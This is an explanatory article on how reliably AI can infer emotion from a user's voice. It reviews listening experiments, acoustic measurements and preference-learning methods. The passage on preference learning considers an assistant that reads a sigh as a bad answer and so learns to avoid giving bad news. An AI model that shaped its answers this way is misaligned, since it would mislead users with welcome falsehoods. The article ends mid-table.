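# How reliably AI can infer emotion from a user's voice, and what follows for learning preferences from it

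## From a tone of voice to a preference: the chain of inference

For a long time, voice assistants used one program to turn speech into text and a language model to answer the text. An audio language model processes the sound directly, so it also receives paralinguistic cues, which are anything in speech other than the words that may carry information, such as pitch, loudness, tempo, pauses, voice quality and laughter. Prosody is a narrower term for the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality with which someone speaks the words. An assistant that could tell from such cues how its users feel might also learn, without asking, which answers they like. That would take several separate inferences, and a small example shows all of them.

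A user asks a voice assistant whether the railway owes her a refund for a cancelled train. The assistant explains at some length that it does not. She sighs, waits two seconds and says "fine".

The assistant first needs accurate audio. A transcript would contain only one word, without the sigh or the pause. The assistant can detect the sigh only if the microphone picks it up and the noise filter doesn't remove it, and it can measure the pause correctly only if network delay doesn't lengthen it.

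The next step is expression, meaning what her delivery conveys. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a customer's "that's fine" can be a concession, a joke, a withdrawal or a sign of frustration. Sighs are just as ambiguous. *Sighing in Interaction*, a study of 54 sighs in recorded American conversations, compares two that sounded the same and came just before the answer to a question. One, in an ordinary conversation, was part of getting ready to speak and carried no detectable feeling. The other, in a news interview about a company's decision to end home working, began an exasperated complaint. The setting and the words that followed distinguished them, so a program that classified the sigh alone would have given both the same label.

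What she feels is a further matter. A sigh can come from relief, which listeners recognise in sighs almost without fail according to *The Nonverbal Communication of Positive Emotions*, and it can also simply reset the breathing, an effect that *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* describes as independent of any audience. People seem to know this about themselves and forget it about others: in a 2008 questionnaire by the psychologist Teigen, which *Sighing in Interaction* reports, participants put other people's sighs down to sadness and their own to a wider range of emotions. The link between sigh and feeling also varies from person to person. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sighing Dynamics as a Candidate Digital Biomarker for Anxiety in Daily Life*, gave volunteers shirts with breathing sensors and asked them several times a day how anxious they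 were. Among the 33 who supplied enough data, healthy participants tended to sigh more when they felt more anxious, while the link was weaker in participants with anxiety disorders. (The sensors counted any breath of at least twice the wearer's median volume as a sigh, which lets in some deep breaths from ordinary activity.)

Suppose she really is annoyed. The cause could be the answer, its length, the railway, or the hour she has already lost. Her voice offers a little help. *Emotion appraisal dimensions inferred from vocal expressions are consistent across cultures* compared listeners in Australia and India who judged from emotional speech what sort of situation had caused the emotion, and found their inferences consistent. But knowing the sort of situation doesn't identify the particular event, and the pitch of her "fine" doesn't show whether the assistant or the railway annoyed her.

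The last step is to infer what she prefers, and even annoyance at the answer itself does not settle that. If the railway owes her nothing, the correct answer is unwelcome, but she may well prefer it to a reassuring false one that leads her to file a claim. An assistant that treated her sigh as evidence of a bad answer would learn to avoid giving bad news.

An assistant that is moderately accurate at each of the five steps can still make a mistake somewhere in the chain most of the time. If it got each step right four times in five, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and the assistant can make a mistake at one step and still infer the right preference by luck.

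### What instruments measure in a voice

*Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) uses a fairly typical set of measurements. Software tracks the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. The useful measures are its floor and range. Intensity, which listeners hear as loudness, is measured by its mean and range. The duration of a sentence with a known number of syllables gives the tempo, and pauses are timed directly. Voice quality is harder to measure, but the share of acoustic energy below 1,000 hertz captures part of it, since a sharp voice has more energy at higher frequencies.

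Bänziger and colleagues standardised every measure within each speaker because voices differ so much. Women's fundamental frequency, for example, is far higher than men's. An assistant has no such baseline for a new user, so it cannot determine whether a low, slow "fine" is unusually low and slow for that person.

Researchers often place feelings on two scales instead of naming them. Activation, which many papers call arousal, is how calm or excited a state is, and valence is how negative or positive it is. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (West, Mulligan and Lindquist, 2026) traces the scheme to James Russell's circumplex model, which treats the two as independent. Panic and elation are both high in activation but opposite in valence, while sadness is negative and low in activation. Valence matters more for learning preferences because it reflects whether something pleased or displeased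 the user, but acoustic measurements capture activation much better than particular emotions.

### The lens model

The evidence for that comes from work on the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to explain how people judge things they cannot observe directly. In the model, people combine many uncertain cues from an object into one judgement, much as a lens brings spreading rays of light together. *In the eye of the beholder?* (Scherer, Clark-Polner and Mortillaro, 2011) applies the model to emotion in three stages. In expression, the speaker's state alters breathing and the muscles of the voice, producing measurable cues. In transmission, the cues reach the listener and become impressions, such as "high" or "trembling". In inference, the listener attributes an emotion to the speaker based on those impressions and whatever the context adds.

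Each stage can fail independently. An emotion may not change the voice in a distinctive way, noise may mask the change, or a listener may hear it perfectly but apply the wrong rule to interpret it, because of a stereotype or lack of experience. Researchers can't distinguish these failures from a recognition score alone, so Scherer and colleagues want them to measure both the voice and the listener's judgement on the same recordings.

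A formula called the lens model equation does this:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

Here r_a is the correlation between the emotion expressed and the emotion perceived. R_e is how well the measured cues predict the expressed emotion, R_s is how well they predict the listeners' judgements, and G is the correlation between those two predictions. The second term covers everything the measured cues don't capture, and C is the correlation between what the two predictions leave unexplained.

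Bänziger and colleagues applied it to 304 recordings in which German- and French-speaking actors spoke nonsense sentences with various emotions. For activation, eight acoustic measures accounted for 91 per cent of the match between actors and listeners in the German set and 97 per cent in the French one. The figures were 58 and 37 per cent for anger, and 4 and 27 per cent for happiness, the only positive emotion family in the data. Yet listeners recognised happiness well, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.90, so the recordings must have conveyed it through features that the eight measures mostly did not capture. A better recogniser might detect them. The speakers were also actors, and activation may play a larger part in their strong, typical portrayals than in a mumbled "fine".

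The same scheme works for machines. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, test whether frustration is present in the sound, whether a model perceives it and whether it changes the model's answer. They call this last link utilisation, though in Brunswik's tradition the word means the listener's inference. They had synthetic voices read out 353 tasks, in neutral or frustrated words and in a neutral or mildly frustrated tone. With neutral words, human listeners told the two tones apart in 65.3 per cent of judgements, but none of the eight audio language models reported frustration in more than 3.1 per cent of the frustrated-sounding clips. Seven of the eight answered just as accurately whatever the tone, which would have looked like robustness without the perception test. The sighing user's "fine" likewise combines a neutral word with a mild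 tone.

### Three sources of emotion labels

Any accuracy figure for emotion recognition measures agreement with a label, so its meaning depends on who supplied the label. An intended emotion is the one a speaker set out to express, often on a researcher's instruction. The 280 clips from Debaupte and colleagues are labeled this way. Speakers performed scripts in assigned emotions, and a reviewer discarded performances that did not convey them. An observer label is a rating by someone else who heard the recording. A self-report is the speaker's own statement or rating of what they felt, such as the 0-to-10 anxiety scores that Zhao and colleagues collected.

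Of these, only the self-report is direct testimony about the feeling, and speakers' reports differ from what listeners hear. Most large collections don't rely on self-reports. For *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri assembled 3,252 minutes of speech for which the intended emotion was known, and they expressly set aside whether the speakers felt it. There are practical reasons to use actors. Scherer and colleagues note that real-life recordings tend to be short and noisy, that the true emotion in them is hard to establish, and that films or tasks meant to induce a feeling often induce only a weak one. Actors express emotions clearly and strongly, but with some stereotyping.

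A speech emotion recogniser is a model trained to label recordings. When it outputs categories, researchers usually score it by unweighted average recall (UAR), the share of clips it recognises correctly for each emotion, averaged over all the emotions. If 80 of 100 clips are neutral and the rest cover six other emotions, a recogniser that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 80 per cent but a UAR of 14 per cent, because it scores 100 per cent on one emotion and 0 on the other six.

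Other recognisers output activation and valence as numbers. For those, researchers use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is none:

CCC = 2 · cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is lower when two sets of scores rise and fall together but at different levels. If listeners rate three clips 1, 2 and 3 and a recogniser rates them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.57.

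### Why one reading may not fit everyone

How far a single recogniser could serve all users depends partly on what emotions are, and psychologists disagree about that.

According to basic-emotion theories, evolution gave everyone a small set of emotions, such as fear and anger, each with its own typical expression. These theories allow for some variation, including the in-group advantage, which means that listeners judge speakers from their own culture more accurately. But van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri observe that they seldom predict systematic differences between people. According to constructionist theories, the mind builds emotions from activation, valence, context and learned concepts, instead of having dedicated wiring for each one. If so, emotions should vary widely between situations, individuals and cultures.

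Appraisal theories trace an emotion to the way a person evaluates an event. Angkasirisan (2024), in *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which angers a driver who is late but barely affects one with time to spare. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri conclude that these theories predict variation, but West and colleagues say that causal versions of appraisal theory treat variation as error. The two readings are compatible if the theories expect variation in how people appraise the same event but not in the emotion that a given appraisal produces. If so, an assistant would need to know what its user was trying to do before it could infer much from her sigh.

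### How systems learn preferences

Preference learning means training a system on signals of which outputs people prefer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the standard method. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one (some systems collect ratings instead). A separate reward model then learns to give each answer a number, the reward, so that preferred answers score higher. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer y′, given prompt x, is

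P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Finally, training pushes the language model towards answers with a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from the same formula.

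The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy learned from comparisons, and adds that the source of the labels determines which distinctions it can learn. A sigh doesn't fit this scheme well because it is a reaction to a single answer. If someone sighs at everything on a Monday morning, her sighs would lower the scores of all the answers she hears then, whereas her mood would largely cancel out if she compared two answers in one sitting.

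Implicit signals are attractive because users rarely give explicit feedback and asking for it interrupts them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read a chatbot's answers, and these signals raised the accuracy of a reward model from 55 to 64 per cent. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched chat logs for feedback in what users wrote. Training on the content of that feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Implicit signals can evidently carry some information about preferences, but neither experiment used the voice.

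### Three uses of an inferred feeling

An assistant can use its guess about a user's feelings to adjust its current reply. *EchoChat* (2026) trains a spoken system to do this by scoring each reply on how supportive it is and whether its tone suits the user's inferred state. The inferred emotion serves as context for the reply, and the score does not depend on whether the user cheers up afterwards. Some adjustment happens without such training. *RoleBreak* (2026) re-synthesised the same user utterances in happy, angry and sad voices and found that a spoken model's scores for staying in character varied by 5.6 points and its safety scores by 4.5. If an assistant misreads a sigh at this stage, the user gets a needless apology and can correct the mistake.

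It might also store the note "dislikes long explanations" because of the sigh over the refund, and shorten every later answer. The user may never find out about the note, and so never correct it.

The feeling can also serve as reward, the number that training pushes a system to increase. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), a system drafts several replies to the same moment in a conversation, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion scored +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. Training then favours the replies that scored higher than their alternatives. This provides the comparison between replies that a single sigh lacks, but it requires a simulator, because a real user reacts to a given moment only once. Researchers have also tried prosody as reward. A misread feeling used as reward changes the model itself, and so the answers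 other people get.

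## Listening experiments: how well people recognise emotion in voices from other cultures

*The expression of awe* describes the design that most experiments on hearing emotion across cultures follow. Speakers, often trained actors, try to express a particular emotion while reading nonsense syllables or a neutral text, such as one about the weather. Listeners then choose the best match from a list of emotion words, and their score is the share of answers that match the intended emotion. In the case of the sighing user and her "fine", this design would test only the step from sound to expression, using speakers who are trying to make themselves understood.

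### Nine countries, four German actors

Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001), in *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, asked four German radio actors to imagine situations such as the death of a loved one and act them out using two nonsense sentences. The sentences mixed syllables from six European languages ("Hat sundig pron you venzy" was one). Of the 88 recordings, the researchers kept the 30 that a group of German students had found least ambiguous. They dropped disgust because the students often heard it as anger or sadness. Then 428 students in nine countries chose between anger, fear, joy, sadness and neutral for each recording. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

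The students averaged 66 per cent. Germans did best, with 74 per cent, and Indonesians worst, with 52. The other seven countries were all Western and scored between 62 and 69. Students in all nine countries tended to make the same mistakes, and the error patterns of any two countries correlated at 0.85 on average. Scherer and colleagues argue that shared exposure to Hollywood films is an unlikely explanation, because the actors were German, and cinemas and broadcasters in Germany almost always dub foreign films.

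Accuracy varied widely between emotions. Listeners recognised anger 76 per cent of the time, sadness 71, fear 66 and joy only 42. More than half of them heard three of the six joyful recordings as neutral. That is a poor result for anyone hoping to use voices to learn what pleases people. Students in Indonesia recognised joy only 28 per cent of the time, not far above chance, and mistook frightened voices for joyful ones about a fifth of the time.

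It is less clear why the Indonesians did worse. Accuracy tended to be lower the further the listeners' language was from German, with Dutch and English speakers ahead of Italian, French and Spanish speakers and Indonesians last. But the French-speaking Swiss came second, and when the researchers compared countries in pairs, only the gap between Germany and Indonesia was statistically significant. The Indonesian students may also have been less used to this kind of test, or the translated emotion words may have meant something slightly different to them. Since all the speakers were German, the results don't show how much of the Indonesians' difficulty came from the German voices and how much from the task.

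### The in-group advantage

Studies with other speakers found similar results on average. Laukka and Elfenbein (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, pooled 37 of them, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. People recognised a wide variety of emotions in voices from other cultures more often than chance, both in speech and in non-verbal sounds, and did better still with voices from their own culture. Accuracy was lower and this in-group advantage was larger when the two cultures were further apart on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score countries on values such as individualism. However, according to Bryant (2022), in *Vocal communication across cultures*, very few of the groups came from outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

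An earlier meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), covered faces as well as voices. The in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more exposure to each other, measured by whether they lived in the same nation, how near they were and how much they telephoned one another. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. If this holds for voices, a company that hires mostly majority-group raters to label recordings of minority speakers can expect less accurate labels than minority raters would give for majority speakers.

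Elfenbein and Ambady explain the advantage with the dialect theory. People everywhere share a basic language of emotional expression, but those who mostly interact with one another develop small differences of style, much as they develop an accent. Listeners miss some of the cues when the style is unfamiliar. If so, contact between groups should shrink the advantage, as it does in the 2002 data. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* also considers a competing explanation, that people try harder when they judge their own group. That explanation fits poorly with earlier research cited in *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, which found that listeners can show the advantage without being able to tell consciously which voices belong to their group.

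Language alone also cannot explain why listeners recognise emotion better in voices from their own culture. In *Rhythmic Similarity hypothesis for cross-cultural vocal emotion recognition*, Liang, Choi and colleagues describe an experiment on English speakers from America, Australia, India, Kenya and Singapore, in which listeners still did better with speakers from their own country.

### Dutch and Korean voices

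A fairer test than the nine-country study uses speakers and listeners from two cultures and has every listener judge both sets of voices. Researchers can then tell whether one group of listeners is better at the task, or whether one group of actors expresses emotions in a way that is easier to recognise.

Liang (2025), in *When speech becomes emotional*, ran such a test with eight Dutch and eight Korean actors. They all spoke the same nonsense phrase, made of sounds that exist in both languages, in eight emotions. The 31 Dutch and 24 Korean listeners did not know each other's language, and they had nine options including neutral, so chance was 11 per cent. Dutch listeners were right 47 per cent of the time with Dutch voices and 38 per cent with Korean ones. Korean listeners were right 43 per cent of the time with Korean voices and 36 per cent with Dutch ones. Accuracy was therefore seven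 to nine percentage points lower with voices from the other culture, but both groups were wrong more than half the time even with voices from their own.

The confusions were again similar. When judging their own language, both groups tended to confuse joy with pride, fear with sadness, and anger with irritation. Both also recognised negative emotions better than positive ones. Liang notes that Laukka and Elfenbein found the same pattern across cultures.

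The results for listeners from a third culture are less settled. Liang and colleagues played the same recordings to American and French students, who did 16 percentage points better with Dutch voices than with Korean ones. The French did not do significantly better than the Americans with the Korean voices, although French and Korean have similar rhythms. In the thesis, published later, Liang also compares American and French listeners but reports that the difference between Dutch and Korean voices was slight and not statistically significant. This evidence that culturally closer listeners do better is therefore weaker than the conference paper alone would suggest.

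Some experiments do not find an in-group advantage on both sides. In *Speak or shout?*, Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 25 native speakers of Mandarin and 25 of Arabic, all living in Montréal and proficient in English. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, with a penalty for overusing a label. Averaged over four emotions, the Chinese listeners scored 0.63 with Mandarin speech, 0.41 with Arabic, which they did not know, and 0.37 with English, which they spoke well. The Arab listeners scored 0.56 with all three languages. The recordings may be part of the reason, since there were only two speakers per language and the emotions in the Mandarin recordings had already been easier for native listeners to recognise. Cong, Yurdum and colleagues tested about 1,500 Dutch and Chinese participants with faces, in a balanced design, and found no in-group advantage on both sides. An assistant therefore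 should not apply the average advantage as a fixed correction to any foreign voice.

### Laughs, sobs and other vocal bursts

People usually recognise emotion better in non-verbal sounds than in speech. *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* tested 22 positive emotions in two distant cultures and found that non-verbal sounds conveyed most of them better. In the Montréal experiment, listeners scored 0.69 with sounds such as sobs, shouts and laughter, against 0.59 with speech in their own language, although the difference was significant only for the Arab group. The gain in speed was larger. Pell and colleagues played longer and longer excerpts and found that listeners needed an average of 417 milliseconds of a non-verbal sound to settle on the right emotion, against 765 milliseconds of native speech.

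But this advantage doesn't extend to contented noises such as "mmm" and "aah", which scored only about 0.2 even when played in full. Listeners called them neutral about half the time. The researchers suspect this is because the answer list offered "happiness" but nothing like "pleasure".

Researchers connected with Hume AI, a company that builds models for measuring emotional expression, have run some of the largest studies of these sounds, which they call vocal bursts. In one study, reported by the World Economic Forum (2019), 56 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Singapore responded vocally to emotional scenarios, and more than 1,000 online workers judged the roughly 2,000 recordings. *The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Learning for Audio Workshop* (2024) describes a later collection of sounds that 1,702 people from China, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela recorded at home.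 Each sound was rated by about 85 people, who scored it from 1 to 100 on each of ten emotions. With separate scores, raters can mark a sound as partly amusement and partly embarrassment, which they can't do when they have to choose one emotion from a list.

In a related five-country study, the emotional meanings that people gave to vocal bursts were 79 per cent preserved across countries. This figure comes from comparing the interpretations of whole populations, so it does not mean that a listener would read a stranger correctly 79 per cent of the time. Hume AI also has a stake in the answer, since its *Are emotional expressions universal?* presents the study as the company's own research and uses such findings to support the company's products.

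The way the speakers made the sounds is a bigger reason for caution. In the four-country collection, they imitated recordings that the researchers supplied. *EmoGator* (2023) points out that this could narrow the range of expression. Someone who can copy a recorded laugh may not laugh that way herself. The 2002 meta-analysis found higher cross-cultural accuracy in studies that used imitation than in those that used posed or spontaneous expressions.

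### What the answer list contributes

A list of options helps listeners in two ways. They can guess, and they can rule out answers that clearly don't fit. A standard formula, which *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* applies to judgements of faces, corrects for guessing. If p is the share of correct answers and k the number of options,

corrected score = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 0 then means pure guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy.

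| Listeners and speakers | Options | Correct answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans judging Germans (Scherer and colleagues) | 5 | 74% | 0.68 |
| Indonesians judging Germans (Scherer and colleagues) | 5 | 52% | 0.40 |
| Dutch judging Dutch (Liang) | 9 | 47% | 0.40 |
| Dutch judging Koreans (Liang) | 9 | 38% | 0.30 |
| Koreans judging Koreans (Liang) | 9 | 43% | 0.36 |
| Koreans judging Dutch (Liang) | 9 | 36% | 0.28 |

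After correction for guessing, Dutch students who heard their own language did no better than Indonesians who heard German actors, probably because the Dutch students had a harder task. They had to distinguish joy from pride and anger from irritation, while the Indonesians chose between four very different emotions and neutral. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which emotions the researchers put on the list, even after this correction.

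The correction also does not remove the second kind of help. A listener who can only tell pleasant from unpleasant will do well if the list contains a single pleasant emotion. Scherer and colleagues reply that joy, the only pleasant emotion in their study, should then have been the easiest to recognise, but it was the hardest. This is a good answer to the objection, but it also suggests that listeners may have been poor at telling pleasant from unpleasant emotions in these voices.

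Another way to deal with the problem is to stop listeners from finding the answer just by telling positive sounds from negative ones. In *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2013) gave Swedish listeners only positive options for positive sounds and only negative options for negative ones. The speakers came from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. According to *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, the Swedes still recognised anger, contempt, disgust, fear, sadness, interest and several other emotions. In *Emotion appraisal dimensions inferred from vocal expressions are consistent across cultures*, Australian and Indian listeners judged the situation behind a voice and generally agreed, without any emotion words to choose from. Listeners evidently get some information from the voice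 itself, not just from the answer options. Researchers disagree about how much, and have studied the question mainly in remote communities.

### The dispute over the Himba

Bryant describes how two teams used nearly the same method to test the Himba, seminomadic cattle herders in northern Namibia, and reached opposite conclusions.

Disa Sauter and her colleagues told each listener a short story about someone feeling an emotion, such as fear on meeting a predator. They checked that the listener understood which emotion was meant, then played two non-verbal sounds, one of which expressed it. Himba listeners picked the intended British sound more often than chance for anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness, and British listeners did the same with Himba sounds. Maria Gendron and her colleagues repeated the test and found that the Himba succeeded only when the two sounds differed in valence,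 as a scream and a laugh do but a scream and a sob do not. A re-analysis of Sauter's data did not find this limit.

Gendron's team also let people describe the sounds in their own words. According to *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, the Himba identified only amusement better than chance, while Americans did so for all nine emotions.

Bryant sides with Sauter. Gendron's team did not check that listeners had understood the stories, and 69 per cent of the Himba's free descriptions did not fit the task, which suggests that they had not understood it. Some of the recordings were also poor examples. They included English exclamations such as "Woohoo", and even American listeners recognised triumph only 5 per cent of the time. These serious faults make the Himba's failure weak evidence that emotional sounds lack a shared meaning. But they do not show that the Himba would have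 named the emotions under better conditions. Sauter's method cannot show this either, because the story had already told the listener which emotion to listen for.

The two sides also disagree about whether people learn the answers from the task itself. In a later experiment, the same critics invented sounds for emotions that have no single word in the listeners' languages, such as the urge to squeeze something cute. Americans, Chinese people and Hadza hunter-gatherers from Tanzania all matched several of these sounds to the right story. The critics concluded that people can learn a new category during the test. Bryant thinks the listeners didn't need to, since a high-pitched squeal obviously suits a story about a strong, pleasant feeling. He adds that if people do learn from the task, scores should rise during a session, and he knew of nobody who had checked. Either explanation weakens the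 case that success on such a test proves recognition of a specific emotion. On Bryant's account, listeners only needed to hear that a sound was excited and pleasant.

He prefers a study of the Shuar, hunters and gardeners in the Amazon, because its correct answers do not depend on anyone's theory. American actors looked at photographs of emotional faces and tried to put the same emotion into their voices. Shuar listeners then saw two faces and said which one the speaker had been imitating. They did better than chance for anger, sadness, happiness and fear. *Second Language Ability and Emotional Prosody Perception* lists a similar result from remote villages in Bhutan, so the evidence that some emotional information crosses very large cultural distances does not depend on the Himba results. The Shuar test is valid, but it measures only whether listeners can tell which photograph an actor was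 copying.

### Actors, and the recordings researchers keep

Liang points out that acted speech avoids the noise of real-life recordings and lets researchers fix the words and aim for one emotion at a time. Liang's actors also relived a personal episode before each recording, so their performances may have been more than imitation.

Researchers then select the clearest recordings. Scherer and colleagues kept 30 out of 88, Liang used the two best-recognised of every four, and Pell and colleagues took only speech that native listeners had already identified at three times the chance rate or better. This makes sense when comparing cultures, because a recording whose emotion nobody recognises is useless, but it means the accuracy figures describe unusually clear voices. If actors exaggerate in conventional ways and researchers discard recordings that don't fit the convention, listeners may agree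 on a label because they know the convention, and their agreement doesn't show that the speaker felt the emotion.

Listeners find weaker expressions of emotion harder to recognise. *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis* had Canadian and Chinese listeners judge emotion in speech in three languages, and their accuracy rose with the intensity of the performance. *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, which compares spontaneous with posed expression, reports how often listeners agreed when choosing from nine options. On average, 72 per cent chose the most popular answer for high-intensity clips, 58 per cent for medium and 46 per cent for low. Agreement on the low-intensity clips is even weaker than it looks, because the most popular answer would get more than a ninth of the votes even if everyone guessed at random. The figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since for many of the clips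 nobody knew which emotion the speaker was expressing. A mildly annoyed "fine" to a voice assistant is more like the low-intensity clips than like a radio actor's anger.

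## Acoustic measurements: how differently people voice the same emotion

If listeners can recognise anger in a stranger's voice, angry voices must have something in common that software can measure. Researchers have therefore drawn up an acoustic profile for each emotion, and Major and Chatterjee (2026) summarise the usual ones in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*. Compared with neutral speech, angry and happy speech is louder, faster, and higher and more varied in pitch. Frightened speech is higher and faster, and sad speech is lower, flatter, quieter and slower. People with no acting training produce similar patterns when they try to express these emotions, according to *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody*.

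Anger and happiness have the same profile on this account, which helps explain why simple measurements capture activation so much better than valence.

Many later researchers built on a 1996 study by Banse and Scherer, who measured 29 acoustic features in 14 emotional states. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) summarises the results: hot anger sounds high and bright, sadness quiet and thin, and boredom low, quiet and slow. For happiness and cold anger, however, the measurements predicted listeners' judgements less well, or it was unclear which features mattered. These gaps are a problem for an assistant that has to tell from a user's voice whether an answer pleased or annoyed them.

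Larrouy-Maestri and her co-authors then went through the literature that cited the 1996 study up to 2021, expecting to assemble a definitive description of each emotion, and found no consensus. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri cite three studies that link sadness to low, moderate and increased variation in pitch, respectively. Angry speech is usually described as varying more in pitch than neutral speech, but the 1996 study described hot anger as having limited pitch fluctuations. Even when studies agree on the direction of a change, they rarely establish its size. A sad voice is often lower than the same person's happy voice, but nobody has worked out how much lower it must be to sound sad.

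Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers label emotions. Joy and amusement raise the pitch while lust and admiration lower it, so the profile of "positive emotion" depends on which ones a researcher includes. One influential review counted anxiety, panic and worry all as fear. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues point out that discarding clips that judges fail to recognise can also bias the profile, because the remaining clips are more alike.

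### A model of 432 speakers

Averaging published results hides differences between speakers, and research teams measure voices in different ways. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri therefore analyzed the original recordings. They requested 200 collections, obtained 42 and kept the 24 that met their requirements, which included healthy adult speakers, whole sentences and a known intended emotion. These contained 3,252 minutes of speech by 432 people, who spoke 2,963 different sentences in an angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad, surprised or neutral tone.

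The same software extracted 88 features from every recording. The researchers condensed these into seven uncorrelated factors, which kept 57 per cent of the variation in the original features:

- voice quality
- loudness
- pitch and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract)
- rhythm and tempo
- shimmer, which is unsteadiness in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next
- variation in pitch
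- a coefficient called MFCC 3, which describes part of the shape of the sound spectrum

Their fullest model gives a recording a score for each emotion e:

score(e) = a_e + Σ_k (g_ek + c_ek + s_ek + p_ek) · x_k

x_k is the recording's value on factor k. The coefficient g_ek belongs to the global mapping, which is the same for everyone, and c_ek, s_ek and p_ek are deviations from it for the speaker's culture, sex and individual voice. "Culture" means a combination of language and country, such as Canadian English. The term a_e combines the intercepts, which allow for some emotions being more common in the data than others. Neutral always scores 0. The model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, and it predicts the most probable emotion.

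Some groups and speakers have few recordings, so estimates of their deviations could be very inaccurate. The model reduces this risk by pulling estimates for small or extreme groups towards the average.

An invented example shows what the deviations do. Suppose the only options are anger, happiness and neutral, and all intercepts are 0. A recording is one unit louder than average and average in every other way, so only the loudness coefficients matter. The speaker could be Adam or Ben, two men from the same culture. Adam gets much louder when he is angry, but Ben doesn't.

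| Loudness coefficient | Anger, Adam | Anger, Ben | Happiness, both men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Culture | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Sex | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Individual | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Score | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

If the speaker is Adam, the model gives probabilities of 74 per cent for anger, 16 for happiness and 10 for neutral. If Ben makes the same sound, it gives 27 per cent for anger, 45 for happiness and 27 for neutral, so it predicts happiness. With only the global coefficients, the model would give anger 46 per cent and happiness 37 for either man.

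To score each emotion, the model adds up the contributions of all seven factors. In van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's published example of a male speaker of Kenyan English, loudness added 4.8 to the score for anger and variation in pitch added 2.7, while voice quality subtracted 2. The other factors and the intercepts brought the total to 6.6. The next-highest emotion scored 0.9, so the model predicted anger with near certainty.

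### Shared and individual patterns

The link between sound and emotion was fairly consistent within any one collection but varied a great deal between collections. The researchers measured this with I², the percentage of the variation between studies that chance differences in sampling cannot explain. It was between 87 and 98 per cent for every combination of emotion and acoustic factor. These values are high partly because of the amount of data, since precise estimates raise I² even when the differences are modest, but they still mean that a profile from one collection may not hold in another.

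A model with cultural deviations fitted the recordings better than one with only the global mapping, and a model that also included sex and individual speakers fitted best. To measure how much each level contributed to the predictions, the researchers added up the absolute sizes of all the terms in the winning emotion's score and calculated each level's share of the total. For Adam's anger in the invented example, the global mapping's share would be 1.0 out of 2.0, or half. In the real data, it was only about 20 to 25 per cent. Individual differences contributed most for every emotion except surprise, and culture came second for most emotions.

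This does not mean that only a quarter of vocal expression is universal, because a deviation that cancels part of the global mapping counts as much as one that reinforces it, and individual deviations can also reflect chance features of a person's recordings. There was still a common core, in that a given emotion in one culture or speaker tended to resemble the same emotion in others more than it resembled a different emotion, and women's anger was closer to men's anger than to anything else.

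Sadness had a distinctive global profile, but the profiles of fear, happiness and surprise were similar to one another. The model with only the global mapping often labelled happy speech as angry and neutral speech as sad. An assistant that made the same mistakes would treat some satisfied users as displeased with its answers.

### Familiar speakers and strangers

Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri report two kinds of unweighted average recall (UAR). They calculated the lower scores on speakers left out of training, to check that their method worked about as well as a standard classifier, and the higher scores on the same recordings they had used to fit the models.

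| Model | Speakers in the test | UAR |
|---|---|---|
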